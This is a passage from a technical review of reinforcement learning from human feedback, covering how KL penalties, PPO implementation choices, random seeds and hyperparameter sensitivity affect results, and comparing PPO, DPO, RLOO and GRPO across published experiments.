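The proofs make simplifying assumptions that limit what they can predict. Razin and colleagues assume exact gradients and, for some results, a policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer. The bound from Tang and colleagues becomes uninformative when the policy moves far. For example, if the favoured kind of answer had made up 0.01% of the training data instead of 1%, the bound would allow an error of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. In their analysis, sampling one answer per prompt is also best when every answer takes the same resources, whereas GRPO needs several to form its average. The analysis covers how precisely a batch measures the objective, not how fast a policy learns.

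A large change in the formula also doesn't have to mean a large change in the model. Between β = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the optimal odds for the two career answers rise by a factor of more than 60 million, but the probability of the better answer rises only from 88% to nearly 100%, and the average reward by 0.12 points. If the reward model ranked the two answers the wrong way round, the same change in β would take the worse answer from 88% to nearly 100%. Across thousands of prompts, the net effect depends on how often, and by how much, the reward model is wrong about answers that no one has labelled. The equations contain no term for that error, so only training runs at several settings, judged by something other than the reward model, can show how much quality changes between them.

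## Experiments that vary settings and random seeds

The first large experiments on settings and seeds trained small neural networks to control simulated robots. The network moves the robot's joints and earns a reward for tasks such as running. Each run takes so little compute that researchers can repeat it dozens or even thousands of times. Many of these experiments used PPO, and RLHF code inherited several of the choices they tested.

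### Simulated robots

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained trust region policy optimization (TRPO), PPO's predecessor, ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test on them gave p = 0.0016. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so a single split shows that seeds alone can produce such a difference, but not how often they do.

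Most researchers at the time ran this risk. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson's team reviewed used five seeds or fewer. If two methods truly differ by one standard deviation across seeds, a t-test on five runs of each detects the difference less than a third of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 17 runs of each.

Henderson and colleagues also changed settings one at a time. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, PPO averaged a score of 2,790 with a policy network of two 64-unit layers and only 61 with layers of 400 and 300 units. One implementation of TRPO scored 2,980 with the larger network and 2,674 with the smaller one, so size alone doesn't explain PPO's low score. The average PPO update changed the larger network's policy 33.5 times as much as the smaller one's, measured by KL divergence. The default learning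 rate and clipping range suited only the smaller network, so the experiment measured the effect of that mismatch as well as the effect of size.

The choice of code mattered too. Three public implementations of TRPO, with the same size of network, averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, looked for the cause of such gaps in the code. Besides clipping, which many researchers credited for PPO's advantage over TRPO, the standard PPO code contained nine choices that the original PPO paper barely mentioned or left out, such as scaling the rewards, clipping the value model's predictions and lowering the learning rate during training. Engstrom and colleagues trained both algorithms with and without these extras and averaged each result over at least 80 agents.

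| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the extras | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the extras | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

The extras raised PPO's score by 17% to 20% on every task. On Walker2d, adding them changed the score by up to 557 points, while switching between PPO and TRPO changed it by at most 242. The comparison between the two algorithms is slightly uneven because the team searched for the best combination of extras for TRPO but gave PPO the standard one. That may account for some of TRPO's lead on Humanoid, but it does not affect the comparison of PPO with and without the extras.

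The team also removed clipping from PPO and searched for the extras that worked best without it. This version did as well as ordinary PPO on Humanoid and 13% worse on Walker2d, so clipping helped on only some tasks. Even with clipping, the largest probability ratios regularly exceeded the limit, which fits the earlier point that clipping does not cap the size of an update.

For *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, the largest of these early studies, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents on five tasks. They built one program that let them vary more than 50 choices. They sorted related choices into groups, set each group at random around a configuration that worked, and included the learning rate in every group. They varied choices together because some interact, as the learning rate and batch size do, and changing one at a time can then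 mislead. They didn't set all the choices at random at once because almost every agent would then have had at least one setting bad enough to stop it learning. They ran each configuration with three seeds and used the median score.

The study compared two values of a choice by the 95th percentile score of the configurations that used each value. This is roughly the score a researcher could expect after tuning the other choices in the group with 20 random trials, which makes it more useful than the average or the best result.

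Some choices had large effects. Starting the policy's last layer with smaller weights raised performance on Humanoid by 66%, although papers rarely mention how those weights are set. Normalising the value model's targets was crucial on two tasks, helped slightly on two more and clearly hurt performance on the fifth. Many other choices hardly mattered. Clipping ranges of 0.2 and 0.3 did reasonably well on all five tasks, as did a λ of 0.9, and the exact threshold for clipping gradients made little difference. A researcher who already knew which choices mattered could have skipped much of the search, but learning this required the full experiment.

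### What carries over to language models

Some of these findings don't apply to RLHF. A language model starts with trained weights, so nobody has to choose the scale of its last layer's random weights. Its inputs are tokens, which don't need normalising as a robot's joint angles and speeds do. Two RLHF runs from the same SFT model start with the same policy weights, which removes one source of variation that Henderson and colleagues named. The other sources remain, and if the seed also changes the earlier stages, the runs use different reward models.

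The statistical lessons and the warning about interactions apply to RLHF unchanged, but the scoring of runs is harder to transfer. In the robot studies, the reward was the goal, so a setting that raised it was better by definition. In RLHF, over-optimisation can raise the reward without improving quality, so each setting in a sweep needs a separate judgement of quality from people or another model, which adds cost and noise.

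### How a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) tested many of the same choices on a language model with a learned reward model. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Chinese version of Meta's LLaMA for two epochs on a million instructions. Professional annotators labelled 39,000 pairs of answers for the reward model, and 30,000 of these were used to train it. PPO used 20,000 prompts about helpfulness and 8,000 about harmlessness. It sampled 128 answers per batch and updated on 32 at a time, with learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the policy and 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ for the value model. The team ran most of the comparisons on a random subset of this data and stopped once they could tell the methods apart.

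Plain PPO did well on the usual measures, with training losses settling smoothly and the reward rising throughout, but human and GPT-4 judges did not find the answers correspondingly better. The policy had learned to produce patterns that the reward model overrated. Zheng and colleagues call this pattern collapse, a form of over-optimisation.

Three quantities differed between good and bad runs and gave warning of collapse. In the collapsing run, the KL divergence from the SFT model grew, the answers became longer, and their perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a model finds a text, so the low values meant that the policy had become very sure of a narrow way of writing. The distribution of rewards also changed, from a stable shape to one with a long tail of unusually high scores. A training program can track all of these without human ratings.

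The signals are better for detecting failed training than for comparing models of similar ability, which the team found hard to separate by any such measure. Length and perplexity also changed in much the same way early in every run, including stable ones, which may reflect a bias in the reward model. Stopping training whenever answers grew longer would therefore end some good runs too.

Zheng and colleagues then added constraints one by one, starting with the rewards. Dividing the rewards by their running standard deviation made no difference, although Engstrom and colleagues had found that PPO needed this scaling to reach its best scores on robot tasks. Subtracting the average as well and then cutting off extreme values steadied the training. But with a cutoff of 0.3 standard deviations, the warning signals kept rising slowly, which suggests that the run would have collapsed later. Tight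 limits on the advantages had a similar effect but were harder to tune. Some of these measures conflicted when combined, and the team advises against mixing them.

Only a penalty on the policy itself kept training stable for long. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, the answers improved markedly while the policy's divergence from the SFT model stayed close to zero. Each weaker penalty tested gave higher reward scores and more drift. Anthropic's researchers had earlier found no significant effect with a coefficient of 0.001. The results are compatible because a penalty fifty times weaker does very little unless the reward scores are also much smaller.

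An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its token choices varied, also worked with the right settings. But the team had to limit the size of the bonus, and runs failed when that limit changed by only 10%. The team recommends the KL penalty for this reason.

More stable training did not always produce a better model. In one variant, the team computed PPO's ratios against the fixed reference model instead of the latest policy. Combined with the KL penalty, this change made training more stable but the final policy worse.

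Several of these choices had a different effect on the language model than on the robots.

| Choice | Simulated robots | Language model with a learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing rewards by their spread | PPO needed it for its best scores (Engstrom and colleagues) | No visible effect |
| Clipping range ε | 0.2 and 0.3 reasonable on every task (Andrychowicz and colleagues) | Little effect, and no protection from collapse |
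| Clipping gradients | Small gain; the threshold hardly mattered (Andrychowicz and colleagues) | No visible difference between thresholds |
| Clipping the value loss | Harmful at every threshold (Andrychowicz and colleagues) | Training converged when combined with reward scaling |
| Normalising advantages | Little effect (Andrychowicz and colleagues) | Steadied training when combined with tight clipping |

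The agreement on gradient clipping and the clipping range gives a newcomer two settings to leave alone at first. There is less agreement on value loss clipping. RLHF inherited it from the standard PPO code, and the summarisation pipeline described earlier uses it, even though the largest robot study found it harmful.

Initialization mattered more for the policy than for the value model. A policy that skipped SFT lost much of its ability to write sensible text, while starting the value model from the SFT model instead of the reward model led to similar final results. Training the value model alone before PPO made the first updates steadier. The reward model's accuracy improved only slowly after the first 200 of its 1,000 training steps, but PPO did poorly with the 200-step version. This supports the argument by Razin and colleagues that accuracy alone doesn't show how well a reward model will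 work for training a policy.

Zheng and colleagues combined the best options into a recipe called PPO-max. It normalises and clips the rewards, applies the KL penalty, trains the value model first, and mixes in pretraining text. Because it normalises the rewards before subtracting the penalty, its β should transfer better to another reward model. The recipe stayed stable for 10,000 steps. In English, human judges preferred its answers to the SFT model's on 62% of harmlessness prompts and preferred the SFT model's on 5%. On helpfulness prompts, the figures were 44% and 30%. These comparisons show that the whole recipe worked, but not how much each part contributed, because the judges did not compare PPO-max with a version that had only the KL penalty.

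### Settings that mattered little at OpenAI

The appendix to the InstructGPT paper describes a less fragile process, at least for the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues changed its learning rate by up to 50% and got similar performance, and the learning rate schedule did not appear to matter much either. But they found training "quite sensitive to the number of epochs", because the model quickly overfitted when trained for more than one. The epoch test was more severe, since adding even one full epoch doubles the training, while a 50% change in the learning rate is small.

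In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, 6-billion-parameter reward models were stable across a wide range of learning rates and led to policies as strong as those trained with 175-billion-parameter reward models, which were less stable to train. OpenAI therefore used one 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size. That reward model started from a language model already tuned on public datasets, but starting from plain GPT-3 or an SFT model gave similar results.

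The weight on pretraining text, γ, did not need precise tuning. Values of about 20 or more restored the 1.3-billion-parameter model's scores on public benchmarks, and 27.8 worked for models from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters. Human ratings hardly depended on the exact value, although the reward model's score fell as γ rose. A researcher who selected γ by reward alone would therefore have chosen a low value and lost benchmark performance with little or no improvement in human ratings.

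A stronger KL penalty could not replace this term. Ouyang and colleagues set γ to zero and raised the KL coefficient β as far as 2.0, a hundred times its usual value. The declines in benchmark performance remained, and the reward dropped sharply. Someone who searched only over β might have concluded that RLHF inevitably damages these abilities.

Anyone copying the settings also needs a detail from the appendix: PPO started from separate SFT models trained for two epochs with 10% pretraining text mixed in, not from the 16-epoch SFT models that OpenAI evaluated as finished models. For these starting models, OpenAI tried five learning rates at the two smaller sizes but only three at 175 billion parameters, where each trial took more compute.

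These reports come from a team that had already found a working configuration, and most are one sentence long, with no figures for the variation between seeds. They suggest that small changes to a good configuration can have fairly little effect on results, but they provide little evidence about how hard it is to find a good configuration from scratch.

### A measure of sensitivity

Words like "sensitive" and "robust" can mean several things, and *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a precise definition. It compares what an algorithm achieves when researchers tune it separately for every task with what it achieves under the best single setting for all of them. Let $p(e,h)$ be the score on task *e* with setting *h*, put on a common scale across tasks. With *N* tasks, the sensitivity is

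$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{e}\max_h p(e,h)\;-\;\max_h\frac{1}{N}\sum_{e}p(e,h).$$

The difference is zero when one setting is best for every task, and it grows as the best setting varies more between tasks. For RLHF, the tasks could be different base models, reward models or sets of prompts. The second term describes the situation of a group that applies a published setting to its own model.

In a hypothetical experiment, researchers run two methods on three base models, with three values of β each, and score the results from 0 to 100.

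| Method and β | Model X | Model Y | Model Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, β = 0.02 | 90 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| A, β = 0.05 | 60 | 80 | 61 | 67 |
| A, β = 0.2 | 40 | 58 | 91 | 63 |
| B, β = 0.02 | 72 | 66 | 60 | 66 |
| B, β = 0.05 | 78 | 75 | 75 | 76 |
| B, β = 0.2 | 70 | 78 | 74 | 74 |

When tuned for each model, method A scores 90, 80 and 91, an average of 87. Its best shared setting averages 67, so its sensitivity is 20. Method B averages 77 when tuned and 76 with a shared setting, so its sensitivity is 1. A company that can tune for every model would choose A, but a research group with one attempt per model would score nine points higher on average with B. A paper that reported only tuned scores would rank A first and would not show that B does better with a shared setting.

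Low sensitivity is not enough to recommend a method, since a method that scored only 10 everywhere would have a sensitivity of zero. The same paper therefore plots sensitivity against performance.

Noise inflates the measure, because the maximum in the first term tends to come from a lucky run. Suppose β had no effect in the table above and each score came from one run, with a standard deviation of 5 points between seeds. The best of three runs would then score about 4.2 points above the true value on average. The best shared setting would score only about 2.4 points above it, because its score is averaged over three models. The measured sensitivity would therefore average about 1.8 points when the true sensitivity was zero, and almost 4 points with 20 values of β. So Method B's sensitivity of 1 is not evidence that β matters for it.

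Testing each task separately can hide hyperparameter sensitivity. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) ran every setting 250 times on several small tasks. An older algorithm called DQN worked well with many learning rates on Cartpole, where the goal is to balance a pole, and with many on Puddle World, another simple task. But few learning rates worked well on both, so DQN was highly sensitive across the two tasks. By analogy, a paper that finds a wide range of good β values on one base model has not shown that the same range will work on another.

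Tuning can also change which algorithm performs best. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets of robot control, navigation and Atari games. The policies learned from fixed datasets, without trying actions of their own during training. Across 49 shared datasets, the algorithm BCQ did better than the algorithm IQL with published settings, but IQL did better after tuning. The importance of the learning rate varied considerably between datasets.

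More encouragingly, Omi and colleagues used the same sweeps to derive default settings that transferred well to other datasets and reduced the tuning needed there. After tuning, the strongest algorithms often had similar overall scores. But the project used nearly a million GPU-hours, about six for each policy, and a language model run usually takes far more than six. The findings about particular settings may also not apply to RLHF, where the policy produces its own training data.

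### Starting models, rewards and prompts

Clay and colleagues varied the starting model, the reward and the prompts, rather than the algorithm's hyperparameters. None of their rewards came from a model trained on human preferences. In the film quotation task described earlier, they used four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, each in three versions: unchanged, trained towards the quotation, and trained away from it. They paired each version with an exact-match reward and a partial-credit reward, for a total of 24 combinations.

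Partial credit could matter more than model size. Qwen3-1.7B finished at 10% with the exact-match reward and about 49% with partial credit. The larger Qwen3-8B, which never produced the quotation before training, stayed at zero with both rewards.

A second task used one problem from a mathematics competition and a 7-billion-parameter model. Before training, the model solved the problem in about 4% of attempts. Training with a reward for the correct final answer raised this to 10%, while a reward that also credited intermediate steps raised it to 92%. A 32-billion-parameter model judged those steps, so this reward was less mechanical than the check on the final answer. When the model was first given supervised training on the correct answer, training with the final-answer reward raised its success rate to 86%.

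These effects are large compared with the 17% to 20% that the code-level extras added to PPO on robots. The scales differ, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that a table of learning rates can leave out much of what affects results. Clay and colleagues designed their tasks to make the contrasts visible, using a single quotation and a single problem, so ordinary training will usually show smaller ones.

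They also trained models on completely random rewards, to see whether the prompts alone could change the outcome. For the open model OLMo 3, they compared 10,000 mixed prompts with 100 mathematics prompts. On the mixed prompts, scores for mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following all collapsed around step 400. On the mathematics prompts, accuracy on a test of school mathematics fell from 86% to about 32%, while scores fell only from 65% to 62% for general knowledge and from 79% to 77% for instruction following.

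In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by contrast, random rewards on a narrow set of mathematics prompts improved mathematics scores. Clay and colleagues explain that this model already gave high probability to correct answers, so training that made its usual answers more likely also made it more accurate. The narrow and broad sets differed in size as well as topic, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of variety from that of repetition. But it shows that a gain on one family of models may provide little evidence about the reward. A group testing a new reward or setting needs a second family of models, and preferably a run with random rewards for comparison.

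With exact-match rewards, results can also depend on luck. Qwen3-1.7B starts with a 0.48% chance of producing the quotation, so it would do so 2.4 times on average in 500 sampled answers, but there is a 9% chance that it would never do so and would have nothing to learn from. Two runs with the same settings could therefore diverge early. The paper does not report the number of seeds, so one model's slow start and another's failure may partly reflect when the first successes happened to occur.

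### What one run per setting can show

Many language model papers rely on ablations, in which researchers remove or change one part of a method and train again. If they run each version once and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, two identical methods would differ by more than 3 points in about 29% of comparisons. If eight ablations share one baseline run and that run scored high by chance, all eight removed parts will look more useful than they are.

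Evaluation also adds noise. On a 30-question competition, a model with an even chance on each question has a standard error of 9 percentage points when it answers the test once. Repeated sampling reduces this error, but 30 questions still cannot represent all of mathematics. In the single-problem experiment by Clay and colleagues, each figure is based on 128 attempts. The rise from 4% to 10% is about twice its standard error, so sampling noise could explain it, but not the rise to 92%. For the quotation task they sampled 10,000 answers, which makes the evaluation very precise but does not show how a second training run would have turned out.

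Single runs are particularly weak evidence about stability. If a setting makes one run in five collapse, a researcher who tries it once has an 80% chance of seeing no problem. Even after five runs without a collapse, the collapse rate could be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. Zheng and colleagues don't mention repeating runs with different seeds, so their finding that a 10% change in one threshold ruined training could mean either that training starts to fail abruptly at a certain value, or that runs near that value fail fairly often on both sides of it.

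Other parts of their evidence are more convincing, even without repeated runs. The collapse of plain PPO was large and showed up in several measures at once. The results for different KL penalties came in the order that theory predicts. If five settings had no effect, single runs of each would fall in the predicted order by chance only once in 120 tries. A sweep over several values can therefore be more convincing than a single comparison of "on" and "off", even if every run uses the same seed.

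One-at-a-time ablations also miss interactions. If either of two safeguards is enough to prevent collapse, removing one at a time will make both look useless, even though removing both would ruin the run. Engstrom and colleagues avoided this by training all 16 combinations of four code-level choices, with five seeds and a separate learning-rate search for each combination.

A group with little computing power could use a smaller version of that design. With 16 runs, it could train every combination of four on/off choices once. It would estimate each choice's average effect by comparing the eight runs with that choice on to the eight with it off, giving a standard error of half the standard deviation between seeds. Training a baseline and four ablations three times each would take 15 runs and give a standard error of 0.82 standard deviations. In the combined design, however, a single collapsed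 RLHF run can distort the estimates for all four choices, so the group should count collapses separately and leave out any choice that it already expects to make training fail.

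## Comparisons with methods that have fewer stages

PPO has many settings, and some methods reduce the number by removing models that need them. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no reward model, value model or reinforcement learning. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) remove only the value model. All three have fewer settings than PPO, but their results could still depend heavily on the settings that remain.

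### Deriving DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the closed-form optimum, in which the best policy is the reference model reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Nobody can compute the last term, because *Z* sums over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so the term cancels. Putting the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the unknown optimum then gives a loss that needs nothing but comparisons:

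$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h_\theta(y_c)-\beta\,h_\theta(y_r)\big),\qquad h_\theta(y)=\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with β times the log ratio $h_\theta$ in place of each score. The policy acts as its own reward model, so training needs only one other model, the frozen reference.

At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so every pair has a loss of 0.69 whatever β is. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the answer that suggests a mentor and halves that of "stay positive". The policy then implies that 67% of people prefer the mentor answer if β = 0.5, but only 53% if β = 0.1. For the policy to imply 73%, training has to multiply the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by about 7 at β = 0.5 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

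DPO has no separate reward model whose scale could change, so β should in principle keep its meaning from one project to the next. However, β constrains the policy less tightly than it does in RLHF. When a pair of answers has been judged only once, the loss keeps falling as the policy raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, and it never reaches a minimum. The learning rate and the number of epochs then determine how far the policy moves from the reference model, so they have to be chosen together with β.

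Researchers also have to choose a reference model. Rafailov and colleagues recommend the SFT model that generated the answers in the comparisons. Researchers who reuse a public dataset may not have that model. For this case, the paper suggests first training a reference model on the preferred answers, which brings back an SFT stage with its own hyperparameters.

The source of the comparisons matters because DPO trains only on the answers they contain. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give an example with three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never gives the third. In the only comparison in the data, the first answer beats the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once the second answer has zero probability, so a policy that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the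 time minimizes the loss. PPO rules out that policy because the KL penalty on the third answer would be infinite.

The example concerns which policies minimise the loss, not which ones training tends to find, and real language models give every answer some probability. Xu and colleagues therefore also trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible answers each. DPO raised the probability of one answer missing in the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The learned reward model also gave some missing answers too high a reward, but PPO's penalty limited the effect on the policy.

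### RLOO and GRPO

In place of a value model's predictions, RLOO and GRPO sample several answers to the same prompt and compare their scores. For *K* answers with scores $r_1,\dots,r_K$, the advantages are

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}}=r_i-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j,\qquad A_i^{\text{GRPO}}=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}.$$

Here are both for four answers to the career prompt.

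| Answer | Score | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk to a mentor | 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.18 |
| Take a course | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Set one small goal | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| "Stay positive", five times | −1.5 | −2.67 | −1.57 |

Lambert explains that RLOO's gradient is unbiased because each answer's own score is left out of its baseline. This matters little in practice, because subtracting the mean of all four scores would give exactly three quarters of each RLOO advantage, and a slightly higher learning rate would make up the difference.

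Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. If the four scores were ten times closer together, making the prompt a near-tie, RLOO's advantages would shrink tenfold and GRPO's would stay the same. GRPO therefore gives a near-tie decided mostly by noise in the reward model as much weight as a clear win. The benefit is that the reward model's overall scale doesn't affect GRPO. Because the KL penalty is in the loss, outside the division, a reward model with wider scores no longer weakens it. Instead, the penalty's strength varies by prompt. In the reward model's units, it is about 1.27β for the prompt in the table and 0.13β for the near-tie.

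GRPO, as written out in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), also divides each answer's contribution by its length. Each token of a bad 500-token answer is therefore pushed down a tenth as much as each token of a bad 50-token answer. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a later variant that removes biased normalisation terms, so "GRPO" may refer to more than one algorithm.

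Group size, the number of answers sampled per prompt, is another new setting. Noise in the baseline doubles the variance of an RLOO advantage with two answers per prompt, but increases it by a third with four and by only 7% with sixteen. However, a batch of 512 answers covers 256 prompts in groups of two and only 32 in groups of sixteen.

| | PPO | RLOO and GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model and its settings | Yes | Yes | No |
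| Value model, λ and value-loss settings | Yes | No | No |
| Sampling temperature during training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Clipping range, passes per batch | Yes | Usual in GRPO, optional in RLOO | No |
| β, reference model | Yes | Yes, though some GRPO users set β to zero | Yes |
| Learning rate, schedule, batch size, length of training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Extra choices | None | Group size, normalisation | Source of the comparisons |

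Without a value model, RLOO and GRPO give every token in an answer the same advantage. Hwang and Kim (2026), in *PS-PPO*, criticise this because training then uses as much computation on late tokens that hardly affect the outcome as on early ones that decide it. *PS-PPO* still builds on these methods and describes the value model as a frequent source of instability.

### Two rankings from 2024

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Back to Basics* that PPO was designed to prevent large, noisy updates to networks that start from random weights, a problem RLHF doesn't have because the language model starts out well trained. In their runs, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and turning it off slightly improved the reward. Reward fell each time they lowered λ, which makes PPO rely more on its value model.

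They then compared the methods on summaries of Reddit posts and on dialogue, using Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B with learned reward models. GPT-4 judged each model's answers against reference answers on 1,000 test prompts. The table gives the percentage of wins.

| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
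| RLOO, two answers per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RLOO beat PPO by 10 to 32 points, partly because it generates more answers per prompt. REINFORCE, the simpler method that RLOO extends, generates only one answer per prompt and still beat PPO by 3 to 23 points.

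The PPO result on Llama is suspicious. The PPO policy's dialogue answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO and 104.4 for DPO. Vanilla policy gradient, which is PPO with λ set to 1 and clipping turned off, scored 20 points higher. Changing PPO's settings can therefore remove much of its deficit. This supports the claim that PPO is easy to get wrong, but it is weaker evidence that a well-tuned PPO would lose.

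Ahmadian and colleagues tried three learning rates for RLOO and two for PPO, and they don't describe a search for DPO. They chose the lowest rate they tried, 10⁻⁶, for both PPO and RLOO, so a lower one might have worked better for either method.

Two months later, Xu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about PPO. They removed and restored parts of PPO and found that it needed normalised advantages, large batches, and a reference model that slowly follows the policy as a moving average. With these in place, PPO beat DPO on every task they tried, from dialogue to programming. They also found that DPO improved when the comparisons more closely resembled the policy's own answers.

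Their best-known result is that a 34-billion-parameter model trained with PPO solved 22.4% of a set of competitive programming problems, up from 16.4% for AlphaCode, DeepMind's 41-billion-parameter system. The two systems differ in much more than the training algorithm, so the six-point difference doesn't measure PPO's advantage over DPO. Programming is also better suited to reinforcement learning than career advice is, because running the programs against tests provides a reward with no learned model to exploit.

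The Allen Institute for AI found a smaller advantage for PPO with tighter controls. Its researchers switched from DPO to PPO while keeping the starting model and preference data the same. One of them wrote in *RLHF roundup*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter, that the switch raised the average benchmark score by 1.2 points. Switching to a 70-billion-parameter reward model for a 13-billion-parameter policy helped on some benchmarks but not others.

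### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, compared seventeen algorithms in more than 3,500 runs, with the same tuning budget for each. They tried 27 combinations of settings per algorithm, using three learning rates, three weights on the KL term and three values of one algorithm-specific setting. The policy and the learned reward model each had 2 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter model judged each policy's answers against the SFT model's on 200 prompts.

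| Method | Wins on summaries | Wins on dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO, with new comparisons during training | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

The difference between two of these figures has a standard error of nearly 5 points from sampling noise alone. GRPO's 17-point lead over PPO on summaries is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its 9-point lead on dialogue is less certain. The order of the top three methods could easily change with a new sample. Spangher and colleagues also estimate that their judge is right only about 70% of the time.

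This confirms the ranking by Ahmadian and colleagues under fairer, though not entirely fair, conditions. The search varied one setting specific to each algorithm. For PPO, this was the sampling temperature, with values of 1, 1.5 and 2. The search left out λ, clipping, the number of passes over each batch and everything about the value model. For GRPO, it was group size, which is central to the method. The same number of trials therefore covered a larger share of the settings that matter for GRPO than for PPO. A PPO expert might well do better, but a newcomer with 27 runs would probably get results similar to those in this table.

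Most of the best configurations used a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, the lowest in the search and a tenth of the lowest rate that Ahmadian and colleagues tried. The models differ, but both searches suggest that researchers often start with a learning rate that is too high.

RLOO and GRPO may perform about equally well. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) used each method to train the same early SFT model to locate items on a screen, a task that a program can score. RLOO averaged 65.7% and GRPO 65.3%. This was a minimal check, and it did not test how either method performs with a flawed reward model.

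*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports about 240 experiments with one codebase and Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The models were trained on school mathematics, and a program checked their answers, so none of the results involve a learned reward model. At 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO that sampled four answers per prompt scored 58.0%, compared with 54.4% for SFT and 49.1% for DPO. At 0.5 billion, DPO scored slightly higher than GRPO (34.0% against 32.5%). On a harder mathematics test, five methods scored within 0.54 points of one another, so the ranking on the training task did not carry over even to closely related problems.

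Li also compared DPO with 19 of its variants, training each five times. None was significantly better. This is a warning about the many papers that adjust the DPO loss, but the test could detect only very large gains. Because Li used a strict threshold to allow for the 19 comparisons, and scores typically varied by about two points between seeds, a variant would have needed a true lead of roughly seven points to reach significance most of the time. ORPO, which combines preference training with SFT, scored 4.1 points above DPO, but the difference was not significant.

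The only significant result was for SimPO, which scored 11.5 points below DPO. SimPO drops the reference model, divides log-probabilities by answer length and adds a target margin γ. Li set β to 0.1 and γ to 0.5. With these values, SimPO's target is met only when the tokens of the chosen answer are on average *e*⁵, or about 150, times as likely as those of the rejected answer. SimPO's developers used a β of 2 or more, which makes the target far easier to reach, so the low score may be due more to Li's settings than to the method. At 7 billion parameters, with the same β and γ, SimPO came first with 85.8%, ahead of DPO at 83.9%.

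Li discovered late in the project that the software ignored the seed when shuffling the data, so supposedly independent runs of SFT and DPO were identical. When the experiments were rerun with the bug fixed, the rankings at 1.5 billion parameters stayed the same, but scores varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 2 points for DPO at 3 billion. Researchers who repeat runs to measure random variation should first check that the runs differ.

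### How sensitive DPO is

Rafailov and colleagues presented DPO as needing no significant tuning. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, tested this on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, varying the learning rate and β together. They rated the chat answers with Elo scores, which are calculated from pairwise contests, as in chess. At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst settings were about 295 points apart, so the best would win about 84% of contests against the worst. The best setting scored 176 points above the SFT model, but the worst settings scored below it.

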